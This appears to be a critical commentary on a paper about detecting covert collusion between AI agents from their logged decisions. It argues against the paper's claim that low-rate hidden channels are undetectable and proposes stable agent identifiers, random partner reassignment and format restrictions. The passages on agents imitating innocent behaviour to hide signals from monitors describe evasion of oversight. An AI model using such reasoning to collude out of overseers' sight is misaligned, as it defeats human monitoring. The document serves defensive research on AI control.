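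A longer log helps only if the monitor's baseline is accurate enough. Suppose honest reviewers approve 52% of borderline changes, but the monitor's baseline is 50%. Over 100 decisions the error is harmless. Over 10,000, an honest reviewer's approvals will be four standard deviations above the baseline, so the monitor will flag nearly every honest reviewer. Detecting very slight collusion requires an even more precise baseline, and the model or task may change before the monitor has collected enough data.

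The decisions must also be nearly independent, and the monitor must recognise the same agent across sessions. Ghanem recommends giving agents stable identifiers and combining their records across sessions, because a detector that starts afresh each session discards the evidence that slow collusion leaves.

### Does any rate of collusion stay hidden?

Ghanem also claims that detection is infeasible below some nonzero rate of covert communication, and that the detector's true-positive rate there falls to its false-positive rate, making it no better than chance. The paper has no measurements to support this, because its results tables contain only placeholder numbers.

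For a log of fixed length, the bound doesn't produce a threshold of this kind. Whenever the rate makes guilty traces differ even slightly from innocent ones, some test can do slightly better than chance, and the advantage shrinks smoothly as the rate falls. An auditor can call a rate undetectable when the advantage is below, say, five percentage points, but that cut-off is the auditor's choice.

The claim is weaker still when the monitor sees many decisions. In the reviewer example, the largest share of favours that keeps the ceiling at 6% is 1% over 100 decisions and 0.1% over 10,000. This share keeps falling towards zero as the log grows, so any fixed rate above zero eventually exceeds it. Ghanem calculates the 0.005 nats per decision and concludes that a low-rate channel used over a long period can't be caught, without considering how many decisions the monitor will see. Yet the paper's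 discussion of limitations proposes tests that build up weak evidence over many sessions, which suggests that such a channel could be caught.

The claim would hold if a group could communicate without changing the distribution of its traces. The total divergence would then stay at zero over any number of decisions. Ghanem argues that sending more hidden information generally pushes traces further from innocent ones, which would rule this out. But agents may be able to imitate innocent behavior more closely than people can, because a colluder that runs on the same model as the honest agents already behaves much like them.

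Even perfectly hidden messages are of little use unless the group acts on them. If colluding suppliers take turns winning contracts, the pattern of winners will differ from that of honest competition, and the difference can accumulate however well they disguise their messages. The monitor may also be able to intervene, although Ghanem's analysis assumes that it only watches. An operator that randomly reassigns partners or delays messages can disrupt a prearranged rule and see which agents fail to adapt. Simple restrictions, such as requiring tool inputs to follow a fixed format, can also leave fewer ways to hide a signal.
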